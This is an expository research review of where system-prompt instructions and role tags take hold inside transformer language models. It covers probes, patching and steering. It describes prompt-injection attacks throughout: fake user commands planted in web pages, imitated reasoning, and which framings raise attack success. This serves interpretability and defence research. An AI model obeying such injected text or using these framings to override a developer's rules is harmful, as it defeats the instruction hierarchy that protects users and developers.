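# At what depth system prompt instructions take hold inside a language model

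## How a system prompt enters a model, and what "taking hold" can mean

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to set a language model's rules, persona or output format. A bank might use one to keep its chatbot on the subject of banking. A software company might write "Answer in JSON" to get replies in a plain-text format that other programs can parse. The language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. A chat product picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The input starts with the system prompt each time, though the person chatting usually doesn't see it.

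Nearly all chat models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of successive layers. How far up the stack a system prompt instruction takes hold matters to developers who want to know whether a rule governs the replies, and to anyone trying to stop a command planted in a web page from overriding that rule. But "takes hold" can mean at least four different things, and an instruction can do one without doing the next.

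### From messages to tokens

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how it wants its models to behave, lists five roles (OpenAI, 2025): system for messages that OpenAI itself adds, developer for the maker of the application, user for the person chatting, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the results of programs such as a web browser. The application, not the model, assigns these roles. What most researchers call the system prompt is usually a developer message in OpenAI's terms, whereas open models such as Meta's Llama family have a single system role.

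A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so software first uses a chat template to flatten the list of messages into one sequence. The template marks each message with role tags. In Llama 3's template, one special token opens a header, the name of the role follows, a second special token closes the header, and a third marks the end of the message after its text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the result as a continuous stream of system instructions, user questions, retrieved web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning.

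The tags stand beside the text and leave the text itself unmarked. In a standard template the token "JSON" starts out as exactly the same vector of numbers whether it sits in a system prompt, a user's question or a web page. If its role is to make any difference to how the network treats it, information has to travel to it from the tag some tokens earlier, and the network's own computation has to carry that information. (Position gives a further hint, since system prompts tend to come first.)

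### Whose instruction prevails

Role tags indicate a message's authority as well as its source. Ye and colleagues describe the usual convention, in which system prompts outrank user messages, and the model should use tool output as information but never treat it as instructions. The instruction hierarchy is the rule that when instructions conflict, those from the more trusted source prevail.

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) distinguish the instruction hierarchy from plain instruction following because the hierarchy concerns what a model does when instructions conflict. A model that produces faultless JSON on request has followed an instruction, but this doesn't show what it would do if the user then demanded prose. Across the 32 model configurations they tested, average compliance with the higher-ranked instruction was 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt and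 69.6% when tool output contradicted the user.

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority in its Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, "root" rules rank highest. They come only from the Spec, and no message can override them. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, and then "guidelines", which are weak defaults that context alone can override. Tool output, the model's own earlier messages and quoted text inside any message have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some.

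The same document describes how to apply the ranking. The model should first gather every candidate instruction from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages, and give each one the authority of its source. It should then discard any instruction that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-ranked one, has been superseded by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake, and follow the rest.

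Under this procedure, the authority of "Answer in JSON" depends on where it appears. In a developer message, it overrides a user's request for prose. If the user writes it, a developer's instruction to use prose overrides it. In a web page, it counts only as data. Order matters only within a level. A user's second instruction replaces the first, but a later user instruction cannot replace the developer's. A network that had learned only to favour the most recent instruction would therefore appear to follow the hierarchy in many conversations, but it would fail whenever a later instruction conflicted with one from a higher level.

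On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The section on that value now contains an updated "chain of command", OpenAI's name for its ranking of instructions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The order seems to have survived. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. However, the principle on controlling and communicating side effects moved from root level to user level.

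Two changes to OpenAI's Model Spec concern conflicts between instructions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, so a remembered preference for prose does not cancel a developer's "Answer in JSON". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reads the revision as giving more weight to what people want and less to their literal words. That makes compliance harder to score, because a program can check whether a reply is valid JSON but cannot easily check whether the developer would have wanted JSON in that case. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the document is evidence of the company's aims but poor evidence of what happens inside a network.

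Prompt injection exploits this gap. Ye and colleagues define it as low-privilege content taking on the authority of a higher-privilege role, and describe two routes. A user's message can imitate a system prompt or earlier replies in which the model supposedly complied. A web page that the model retrieves through a tool can also contain a fake user command, such as one to send private files somewhere. No mechanism outside the network enforces the ranking of roles as the model reads. The tags are just more tokens, and a trained network has to turn them into differences in behaviour.

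### Layers, the residual stream and attention

Inside the network, each token has a vector. Every layer adds its result to that vector, and later layers work from the sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers, the vector is 4,096 numbers long. This running sum is commonly called the residual stream, the term used in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025). An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Because models differ in size, researchers often give relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 is halfway up Llama 3.1 8B but is the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B.

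A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and it is the only part that moves anything between tokens, so whatever effect a system prompt has on a reply must pass through it at some point. The work is divided among attention heads, 32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. Write $x_j$ for the (normalised) residual vector of an earlier token $j$ as it enters the layer, and $x_i$ for that of a later token $i$. One head then adds to token $i$, on account of token $j$, the vector

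$$c_{j \to i} = a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ come from training. Together they settle what the head copies from the source token and in what form it writes the copy into the later token's stream. The number $a_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the attention weight and settles how much of it arrives:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad q_i = W_Q x_i, \quad k_j = W_K x_j .$$

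Here the query $q_i$ depends on the later token and the key $k_j$ on the earlier one, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The match between query and key gives a score, and the fraction turns scores into weights that add up to one over all tokens up to and including $i$. The full update to token $i$ is the sum of these contributions over all source tokens and all heads, plus the output of the feed-forward part. When a head gives an earlier token substantial weight, researchers say the later token "reads" it.

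Since the weights add up to one, a system prompt shares them with everything else in the context. If a prompt of 20 tokens is followed by a web page of 2,000, a head that spread its attention evenly would give the prompt about 1% of the total. If the keys of the prompt's tokens scored 5 points higher than the rest, each would count $e^5$, or roughly 148, times as much, and the prompt's share would rise to about 60%. A short system prompt can therefore keep a large share of attention in a long context, but only if some heads have learned to pick it out. Even then, a head can attend heavily to "JSON" and pass on no instruction if $W_O W_V$ carries over nothing about the output format.

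After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final token into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Two axes of depth

A statement about the depth at which an instruction takes hold needs to specify both the layer and the position in the text. A 500-token prompt passing through 32 layers produces a grid of 16,000 activations, one for each token at each layer. "The instruction takes hold at layer 12" refers to a whole row of that grid, but it could be true at the word "JSON", false at the user's question, and true again at the last token before the reply.

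Position matters because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which is why $m$ stops at $i$ in the sum above. This restriction applies at every layer, so the activations of a system prompt at the very start of the input are the same whether a polite question or an attack follows. Serving software therefore computes the system prompt's keys and values once, stores them, and reuses them for every conversation that opens the same way.

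The system prompt's activations cannot contain anything about the user's message, so they cannot contain the outcome of a conflict with it. They can hold a thoroughly processed version of the instruction, perhaps with its source attached. The model can weigh "Answer in JSON" against "write me a letter" only at the user's tokens or after them. A study that looked only at the system prompt's tokens could show how the model encodes a rule, but not whether the model follows that rule over a conflicting request.

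The layers also limit what information a later token can get from the system prompt. Attention at layer 5 uses the representations of the system prompt's tokens as they are on entering layer 5. If the network doesn't distinguish "JSON" as part of an instruction from a passing mention until layer 15, later tokens can't use that result before layer 15.

As the model generates a reply, each new token attends to the stored system prompt at every layer, through up to 1,024 heads across all layers in Llama 3.1 8B. The system prompt can therefore keep influencing the model throughout a long reply. The reply also becomes part of the context. Once the model has written an opening brace, that brace is strong evidence that JSON should follow, and by the hundredth token the format may depend more on the previous ninety-nine tokens than on the original instruction.

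### Decoding an instruction

Suppose the whole system prompt is "Answer in JSON" and the user asks for the capital of Peru. In the weakest sense, the instruction has taken hold if a researcher can decode it from the model's activations.

The usual instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier that someone trains on activations from many runs. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$p(\text{JSON instruction} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

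where $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers typically train a separate probe at each layer and compare the accuracies on runs that they held back from training.

A probe reading the token "JSON" will reach high accuracy before the first layer has done anything, because the word is already in the input. To test whether the network represents an instruction, researchers should include comparison runs where the same word has another function, such as "Do not answer in JSON" or "Our client sells JSON software". Ye and colleagues had the same problem when decoding roles. In ordinary conversations, the tags and the style of the text are perfectly correlated, since user text carries user tags and also looks like questions, so a probe might learn either. They therefore wrapped identical passages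 of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained their probes on those, which left only the effect of the tags to learn.

Even a well-controlled probe tests only whether the instruction is present, because the researcher chose $w$ and the network may have no weights that read along that direction. A probe can also fail when the instruction is present, because the network might encode it in a form that no linear classifier can pick up.

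### Following the information to later tokens

The next meaning is that the instruction's information has moved to later tokens. A probe can establish this too, if the user's question is word for word the same in every run and only the system prompt varies. The question's tokens then start out identical, so if a probe trained on the activations at "Peru" can identify which system prompt came before, attention must have carried the difference there. It might still be information that no later layer uses.

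Activation patching gets at use. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, saves the activations from one run, and puts some of them into the other to see whether the output changes. Pola and Balasubramanian write the operation as follows, for a base prompt $B$, a source prompt $S$, a layer $\ell$ and a chosen set of token positions $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} h_i^{(\ell)}(S), & i \in \mathcal{M} \\ h_i^{(\ell)}(B), & i \notin \mathcal{M} \end{cases}$$

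The network then resumes from layer $\ell$ with the altered activations. In one of their tasks, the prompt lists two pairs, fruit with mango and metal with iron. The base prompt asks for the value paired with fruit, and the source prompt asks for the value paired with metal. If inserting the source run's activations changes the answer from "mango" to "iron", the answer has flipped. The flip rate is the share of test items whose answers flip.

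When the researcher swaps the activation at the word "fruit" at layer 20, later tokens have already received information from the original word in the layers below, and the replacement affects them only from layer 20 up. If the answer flips, this shows that the upper layers still use information from this word. If it doesn't, this suggests that information passed on in earlier layers had already settled the answer.

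Pola and Balasubramanian found high flip rates at the instruction's key words from the earliest layers up to a layer they call the onset, and rates close to zero above it. At the last token before the answer, which they examined in Llama 3.1 8B, swaps do almost nothing below the onset and begin to flip answers after it. This illustrates the two-axis problem, because the same layer can be too late to change the instruction at one position and too early at another. As a control, they swapped tokens that were identical in both prompts, and this flipped no answers.

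Patching also has limits. It detects only differences between the two prompts, so it misses anything they share, including whatever signals to the network that the text is an instruction. If information can reach the answer by two routes, blocking one may not stop it. These results also come from one-word answers, so they don't cover longer answers, in which later tokens can attend to the instruction again.

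The fruit-and-metal task also puts the instruction after the facts, so the model can retrieve "mango" while processing the word "fruit". A system prompt comes before the material it governs, so the model can't retrieve anything from that material while processing the prompt. An onset layer measured with one order may not carry over to the other.

### Changing the work, and changing the answer

An instruction can reach later tokens without being used. In a stronger sense, it takes hold when it changes how the network processes the user's request. To answer the question about Peru, the network has to retrieve "Lima" whatever the format, and the JSON instruction might leave that retrieval alone and alter only the later steps that wrap the answer in braces. An instruction to reply as a hostile critic might alter much more of the processing, and start earlier.

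The simplest test compares the activations for the same question with and without the system prompt, layer by layer. Similarity scores such as Centred Kernel Alignment (CKA) condense the comparison into one number per layer. A drop in similarity may mean that the network is processing the request differently, or only that the tokens carry extra information that the network doesn't use. Patching can help distinguish these cases. A researcher can take the activations at the question's tokens from a run with the JSON prompt and insert them into a run with no system prompt. If the reply now opens with a brace, those activations contained something that later steps act on. If the reply stays in prose, the difference at those tokens was not enough alone to change the format, at least at that layer.

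In the strongest sense, an instruction takes hold when it determines the output, so that the output would have been different without it. To show this, a researcher has to remove or change the instruction and check that the reply changes with it. A JSON reply alone does not show that an instruction to use JSON took hold, because a model with no system prompt will often return JSON to a user who pastes in a JSON file. Experiments in which system and user instructions conflict test this under the hardest conditions.

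Steering approaches the output from the other side, by adding a chosen vector to the activations during a run:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

A common choice for $v$ is the average activation with the instruction present minus the average without it, at one layer and position, while $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding $v$ makes the model write JSON when no system prompt mentions it, then a push in that direction at that layer is enough to produce the behaviour, but the model may not ordinarily produce it that way. Near the final layer, $v$ may do little more than raise the score of the opening brace, which produces JSON without the processing involved in reading an instruction. A large $\alpha$ can also push the activations outside the range that occurred in training, where the network's behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally operates.

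A model's outputs alone can show whether an instruction decides the reply, but not why it fails to. Ye and colleagues make this point about earlier studies that moved instructions from one role to another and often found the output unchanged. The model might have misidentified which role the text came from, or identified it correctly and then failed to follow the hierarchy.

### Decodable everywhere, and disobeyed

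A hypothetical example shows how much the four meanings can differ. Suppose the system prompt is still "Answer in JSON" and the user writes, "Write a letter to my grandmother explaining why the sky is blue." The model replies with an ordinary letter that begins "Dear Grandma" and contains no JSON.

Suppose a researcher trains probes that detect a system prompt's instruction with 99% accuracy at every layer, at the system prompt's tokens, throughout the user's request and at the last token before the reply. The controls are sound, because the probes distinguish "Answer in JSON" from a system prompt that merely mentions JSON, and the user's words are identical in all the runs. The model therefore encodes the instruction, and attention has carried it to the position where the reply begins. On a chart of probe accuracy by layer, the system prompt would appear to have taken hold completely.

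Suppose that at that last token the opening brace and the word "Dear" start with equal scores, that the JSON instruction adds 2 points to the brace, and that the request for a letter adds 5 to "Dear". Between those two candidates, the brace then has a probability of $1/(1+e^{3})$, a little under 5%. Without the instruction, it would be less than 1%. The instruction has therefore changed how the network handles the request, but "Dear" is still much more likely than the brace.

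Patching with a flip rate would miss this. If the researcher swaps in activations from a run whose system prompt reads "Answer in XML", the answer won't flip at any layer, because that run also begins with "Dear". Measuring the change in the brace's score would show at which layers the 2 points disappear. Steering with a vector that adds 4 more points to the brace would put it ahead by 6 to 5, giving it a probability of about 73%, so the model would usually write JSON instead of the letter. This would show that the model can write JSON here if the intervention is strong enough, but not that the system prompt had so strong an effect, which in this example it did not.

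Once the model has written "Dear", it is even less likely to follow the instruction to reply in JSON. Every later token attends to that instruction again at every layer, but also to the opening of a letter. Two hundred tokens into the reply, a probe could still detect the instruction, even though the model has no realistic chance of producing a brace there.

It is unclear from these numbers why the developer's instruction made a difference of 2 points and the user's a difference of 5. The network may have retained the content of the developer's instruction but lost the information that it came from the system prompt. The two instructions would then have had apparently equal rank, and the model would have followed the user's because it was more specific and more recent. Or the source may have been as decodable as the content, but training had never taught the model to give it much weight.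 Marking the source more clearly might fix the first problem but would not fix the second. To distinguish between them, a researcher would have to probe for the instruction's source as well as its content.

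## Where a model represents who is speaking

Researchers can test whether a model represents an instruction's source without testing whether it obeys the instruction. Ye and colleagues built role probes, which are linear probes that estimate from a token's activation which role tag encloses the token. In the models they tested, the probes' estimates depended far more on the style of a text, and in one model on its position, than on its tags. That finding looks solid, but it does not establish their stronger conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model.

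### How the probes work

For each model, Ye and colleagues wrapped the same 250 passages of neutral web text, each up to 1,024 tokens long, in the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. (Reasoning is text that a model writes for its own use before the visible answer, and many chat models now give it separate tags.) At each layer $\ell$ they then fitted one classifier,

$$P_\ell(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})},$$

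where $h$ is the activation of one token, $r$ is a role, and $w_r$ and $b_r$ are learned. Every token thus gets a user score, a system score and so on, which add up to one. The paper calls them Userness, Systemness and the like.

A little algebra shows why constant passages keep style out of the training. Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is the sum of a part $c$ that comes from the passage and a part $t_r$ that comes from the tags. The probe's log-odds for user over tool are then

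$$\log \frac{P(\text{user})}{P(\text{tool})} = (w_{\text{user}} - w_{\text{tool}}) \cdot (c + t_r) + (b_{\text{user}} - b_{\text{tool}}).$$

Because the contribution of $c$ is identical in all five copies, the classifier can distinguish them only by $t_r$. In real conversations, $c$ would also differ by role.

A passage's position could also have revealed its role. Some models nest the reasoning tags inside the assistant's turn, which pushes the visible answer later in the sequence. To control for this, Ye and colleagues put random filler in the reasoning block, discarded its activations, and placed matching filler in front of the passages for the other roles. They also left the tag tokens out of the training data.

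Even with these controls on what a probe learns from, features other than the tags can still change its score after training. If a writing style adds a vector $s$ to the activation, and $(w_{\text{user}} - w_{\text{tool}}) \cdot s$ is large, the user score will rise relative to the tool score even though no tag has changed.

Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also sorted the tokens of real, correctly tagged conversations by role. In a longer write-up of the paper, they report that every model they tried separated user from assistant text well, but fewer separated out reasoning. Their most detailed results come from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which is a favourable case for the method because it separated all the roles unusually well.

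### Correct, missing and false tags

The case study is a short conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. Ye and colleagues ran it through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. They read the probe at the middle layer.

| Style of the text | Score for the matching role, correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
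| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The probes had learned only the effect of tags, yet removing the tags hardly changed their scores. Something else in the text, probably style, must produce nearly the same change along the probes' directions. When style and tags indicated different speakers, style had a much stronger effect on the scores. The reasoning text inside user tags had a user score of only 2%.

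One conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 conversations from two public collections, using four open-weight models. They had each model write new assistant replies so that the assistant text would match its own style. They then compared the conversations with correct tags to the same conversations wrapped entirely in tool tags. Wrapping everything in tool tags resembles a prompt injection through a web page, where the text looks like a user's but arrives as tool output.

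| Model | User score of user-style text, user tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, user tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

The user score stayed between 76% and 88% inside tool tags, whereas it would have fallen to about zero if tags decided the scores. The tags had even less effect on assistant-style text, which had assistant scores of 85% to 98% inside them.

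The tags did have an effect, but it was too small to make tool more likely than user. Taking the averages at face value, the odds of user over tool in Qwen3-30B-A3B were about 20 to 1 inside user tags and about 4 to 1 inside tool tags. The change was similar in Nemotron and a little smaller in gpt-oss-120b.

### The same pattern at every depth

Ye and colleagues ran this comparison at every layer, with a separate probe for each. Style dominates from the early layers on and the tag never takes over, so the traces don't show the network starting with surface cues and working out the true source in later layers. Scores under false tags stay close to scores under correct tags throughout. Scores for untagged text often lie between the two, which is consistent with tags adding a small, fairly steady offset.

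A model's representations can change a lot across layers even when the traces for a few coarse labels stay flat. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to compare a model speaking as the assistant with the same model playing an assigned persona. The personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant but progressively diverged from it across layers, moving towards features for behaviour and style. A role probe would probably classify text from both the assistant and the personas as assistant text.

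When a user's message contained a passage in the style of the model's own reasoning, the passage's reasoning score started low and rose over successive tokens. This makes sense if the network infers the role from accumulating evidence, since a single word has little style. A tag, by contrast, is available in full before the first word of the message.

### System text and position

System prompts have no single style, but they nearly always come first. Ye and colleagues suspected that models might identify system text by its position, as they identify the other roles by style. This could explain an earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

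Researchers took 200 conversations, removed the tags, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. The probes gave untagged text at the very start a system score close to 100%, and the score then declined almost continuously. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it, so its tags did not restore the high score that ordinary chat had received from its early position. The probes could not have learned to link position with role in training, because their training passages appeared at the same positions for every role.

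This may simply be because the system message came first in virtually all of gpt-oss-20b's training conversations. The tag would then have added no information beyond position, so training would not have pushed the model to separate the two. A system message at token 100 would be an unfamiliar input, but ordinary deployments don't contain one. The decline itself is the more practical worry, because it suggests that the network represents a rule near the end of a long system prompt less strongly as system text than it does the opening line.

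Ye and colleagues tested this only on gpt-oss-20b and note that training on system prompts varies a lot between models. That model's format also puts a developer's instructions in a separate developer message, and the probes did not include the developer role. The tag may still affect the model's replies even when the system score is low.

### Shortcuts that models learn in place of roles

Behavioural experiments had already suggested that models use position to identify who is speaking. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked what models learn when developers fine-tune them (train them further) to separate system text from user text. Good results against known attacks don't reveal this, because the attacks always appear in the user's message, and a model can learn what attacks look like instead of learning to separate the roles.

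The researchers demonstrated the problem with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy. Its system prompts limited what it could answer, and the researchers added a sentence that lifted those limits, placing it in either the user's message or the system prompt. A model that tracked the source should refuse in the first case and be much more willing to comply in the second. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original model's rates were 100% and 74%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to who was speaking.

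Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments in a setting where the system prompt sets a task and all user text is data. For example, if the task is to classify whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", the right reply is "Hypothetical". They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples like this, then tested it on attacks that had not appeared in training.

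The model improved, but partly by recognising types of task. It treated requests that resembled the system tasks in training, such as grammar checks, as instructions wherever they appeared. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output barely changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of system prompt extraction attempts it resisted from 33% to 96%.

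The improved model turned out to be relying on closeness to the start of the text. Putting a few bland sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the key instruction cut its success on one simplified attack from 100% to below 50%. On another set of attacks, the same sentences did much less damage when they came after the instruction. To rule out an effect of the sentences' meaning, Wang and colleagues inserted empty filler instead and, in another test, changed only the position numbers the network receives with each token. Both had the same effect. The model seemed to follow whatever came first and to treat the real task and the user's command as equals.

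They attribute this to tags being a weak signal. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, contains little text in chat format, while networks have strong built-in ways of marking the first tokens of any text. They argue that adding data to fix each shortcut would just lead to another.

Their remedy strengthens a signal that always distinguishes the roles. If the last system token has position number $k$, the first user token normally has $k+1$. They changed this to $k+1+d$, with $d$ set to 256 or 512, and fine-tuned the model on sequences numbered in this way. In Llama and Gemma models, the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between their positions. For a token at place $i$ attending to an earlier one at place $j$, that distance becomes

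$$p_i - p_j = \begin{cases} i - j, & \text{both tokens on the same side of the gap} \\ i - j + d, & \text{token } j \text{ in the system prompt, } i \text{ after it.} \end{cases}$$

When the reply begins, every system token is more than $d$ positions away, while the user's text is at its normal distance. Software assigns the position numbers, so a user can't forge them by writing in a particular style.

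With the original training data, the gap raised resistance to prompt extraction from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma-2-9b. Resistance to attacks that tried to force a particular output improved less, from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50% in Gemma, and Llama got slightly worse on one of the four test sets (90% to 85%). Retraining the tag tokens' vectors had almost no effect. The gap did little harm to performance on ordinary inputs, with Llama's accuracy on harmless password checks at 96–97%, compared with 98% for normal fine-tuning. These results are decent evidence that a stronger source signal helps, and other researchers have built such signals into the architecture. But many attacks still succeeded, even in a setting where the model never has to decide which user instructions are legitimate.

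The role probe results on gpt-oss-20b make Wang and colleagues' account more plausible, but they don't confirm it for Llama, which is a different model with different training.

### Do role scores predict behaviour?

Role scores predict what the model goes on to do, which suggests they are more than a quirk of the probes. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 prompt injection attempts against gpt-oss-20b while it worked as an agent summarising web pages. Every attempt used the same planted command and varied only its framing. They measured the average user score of the command's tokens before the model generated any response. The success rate rose almost steadily with that score, from 2% in the lowest-scoring group of attempts to 70% in the highest.

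Ye and colleagues found that the user score predicted an attack's success even in a regression that included the role each framing declared. A rise of 0.1 in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. They included the declared role because framings that claim to come from a user might be more effective attacks regardless of what happens inside the network. In a separate set of 626 attempts with imitated reasoning, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

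The scores also predict some failures that involve no injection. Across 160 prompts in which system and user instructions conflicted, the ratio of system score to user score predicted which side gpt-oss-20b would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

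*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) provides an independent check on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. Gupta and Tembey scored how much untrusted text resembled system text, comparing 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. These role scores distinguished successful injections from harmless text with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80 on the two models, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed injections. The direction matches Ye and colleagues' finding, though Gupta and Tembey adapted the method and caution that wording, length or type of attack could account for some of the difference. A measure of the last token's attention to the untrusted text did better than role scores on both models.

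### Whether role boundaries really vanish

Ye and colleagues conclude that role boundaries "dissolve in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. Their own training results fit poorly with this conclusion. The probes could identify which tags surrounded a neutral passage, so tags leave a trace that a linear classifier can find. When text has a strong style, the style outweighs that trace on the probe's scale, but this doesn't mean the trace is absent.

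In the Qwen3-30B-A3B averages, the role probe labels both odds of 20 to 1 and odds of 4 to 1 as "user". If the tag shifted every token's odds by roughly this factor of five, a classifier that allowed for the style of the text could still recover the tag very reliably. The network might also store the tag along another direction, or in a form that no linear probe can read. A role probe would not necessarily detect this, because on neutral text it can use whichever direction works best.

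A footnote in the paper narrows the claim of "the same internal feature" to "overlapping linear projections". Two vectors can overlap along one direction and differ along thousands of others. Researchers could test the stronger claim by training probes to predict the tag, using text in which every style appears inside every tag. If those probes failed at every layer, even with nonlinear classifiers, the case that the boundary disappears would be much stronger. If they succeeded, the network would have the information but not be using it, and training the model to act on the tag would look more promising than making the tag more prominent.

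It is also unclear whether the representation causes the behaviour. Ye and colleagues changed the text and found that both the scores and the behaviour changed, but they did not report changing the representation while keeping the text fixed. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, tried this on gpt-oss-20b after reproducing the direction of the main results. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction hardly affected attack success. However, steering along a direction built to separate successful from refused attempts also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak to detect anything.

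Replacing the activations of a whole passage of imitated reasoning with those of a plainer rewording cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much, so the patching was too blunt to show what caused the drop. Mogford also found that about 95% of the difference between the two versions lay outside the probe's role directions, and that the probe's scores stopped predicting success once style was held fixed. Both findings are weak evidence that the scores are a by-product, since rewording a passage changes much besides its apparent role and the experiment used only 16 requests.

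Charles Ye, commenting on LessWrong as charlescye, largely accepted the steering results. Ye described the probe directions as "downstream measurements" of the model's role feature and said the team's early steering results were not robust. Ye instead bases the causal argument on the fixed-command experiment. Tags, style and plain declarations of a role all change the same scores, and the scores predict compliance. Ye argues that any hidden factor behind both the scores and compliance would have to vary with true tags, respond to false declarations and influence compliance, so it would be role identity or a component of it.

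This argument is reasonable, but it leaves another explanation open. A framing could raise the user score and, separately, make the command stand out from the page or seem more urgent. Compliance would then rise with the score even if what the score measures didn't cause it. The regression on declared role makes this less likely, because the score still predicts success among framings that declare the same role, but those framings also differ in format.

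Experiments that alter the representation directly partly support the idea that networks use something like a role. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined how 25 chat models distinguish their own messages from user and system messages. Writing the coordinates of that separation into the model's representation of a user message was enough to make the model claim it had written the message, so the separation reflects more than formatting. However, 12 of the models lacked it, and the result concerns how models identify their own messages, not how they distinguish system messages from user messages.

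*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of role: whether the user's request makes a command something to carry out or just text to process. Probes could read this role from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with AUROCs of 0.92, even when the link between role and quotation marks was reversed from training. In Qwen, patching along the corresponding direction never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16 of 28, but changed it in 82–98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. So a distinction can be readable well before the layers where patching along it changes the model's next action.

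The late effect is hard to interpret because by layer 18 the direction evidently contains information about which tool to call as well as about role. Both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests, one for the weather and one for a sum, so a direction that encoded only "instruction" versus "data" should have had about the same value in both. Yet swapping the direction produced roughly 82% of the effect of swapping the entire activation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the patch doesn't isolate a difference in role.

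## Where an instruction is read and passed on to later text

An instruction near the start of the input can affect the reply only if information from it reaches later tokens. Researchers have looked for the layers where this happens by swapping the instruction's words, hiding the instruction from later tokens, and copying activations from its last token into another run. Their results suggest that a network gets the information it needs from a simple instruction well before its last layer, but it is much less clear at which layer it starts acting on the instruction.

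### Swapping one word

Pola and Balasubramanian built their patching experiments from pairs of prompts that differ in one short piece of the instruction. In one pair, both prompts contain a small record ("glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange"), followed by a rule to return exactly the value for the requested field, the name of that field, and a demand for a one-word answer. The requested field is "glyph" in the base prompt, where the right answer is "sigma", and "fruit" in the source prompt, where it is "orange". The two prompts line up token by token, so each activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

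For every item, the researchers patched the activation at "fruit" into the base run in place of the one at "glyph", one layer at a time. For a layer $\ell$ and a set of patched tokens $\mathcal{M}$, the flip rate is

$$\text{FlipRate}_{\ell,\mathcal{M}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y \, p\left(y \mid \text{patched}^{(n)}_{\ell,\mathcal{M}}\right) = y_S^{(n)}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $y_S^{(n)}$ is the source prompt's answer to item $n$. The bracket counts 1 if the patched run's most likely answer is the source answer and 0 otherwise, so a patch that merely breaks the model doesn't count as a flip.

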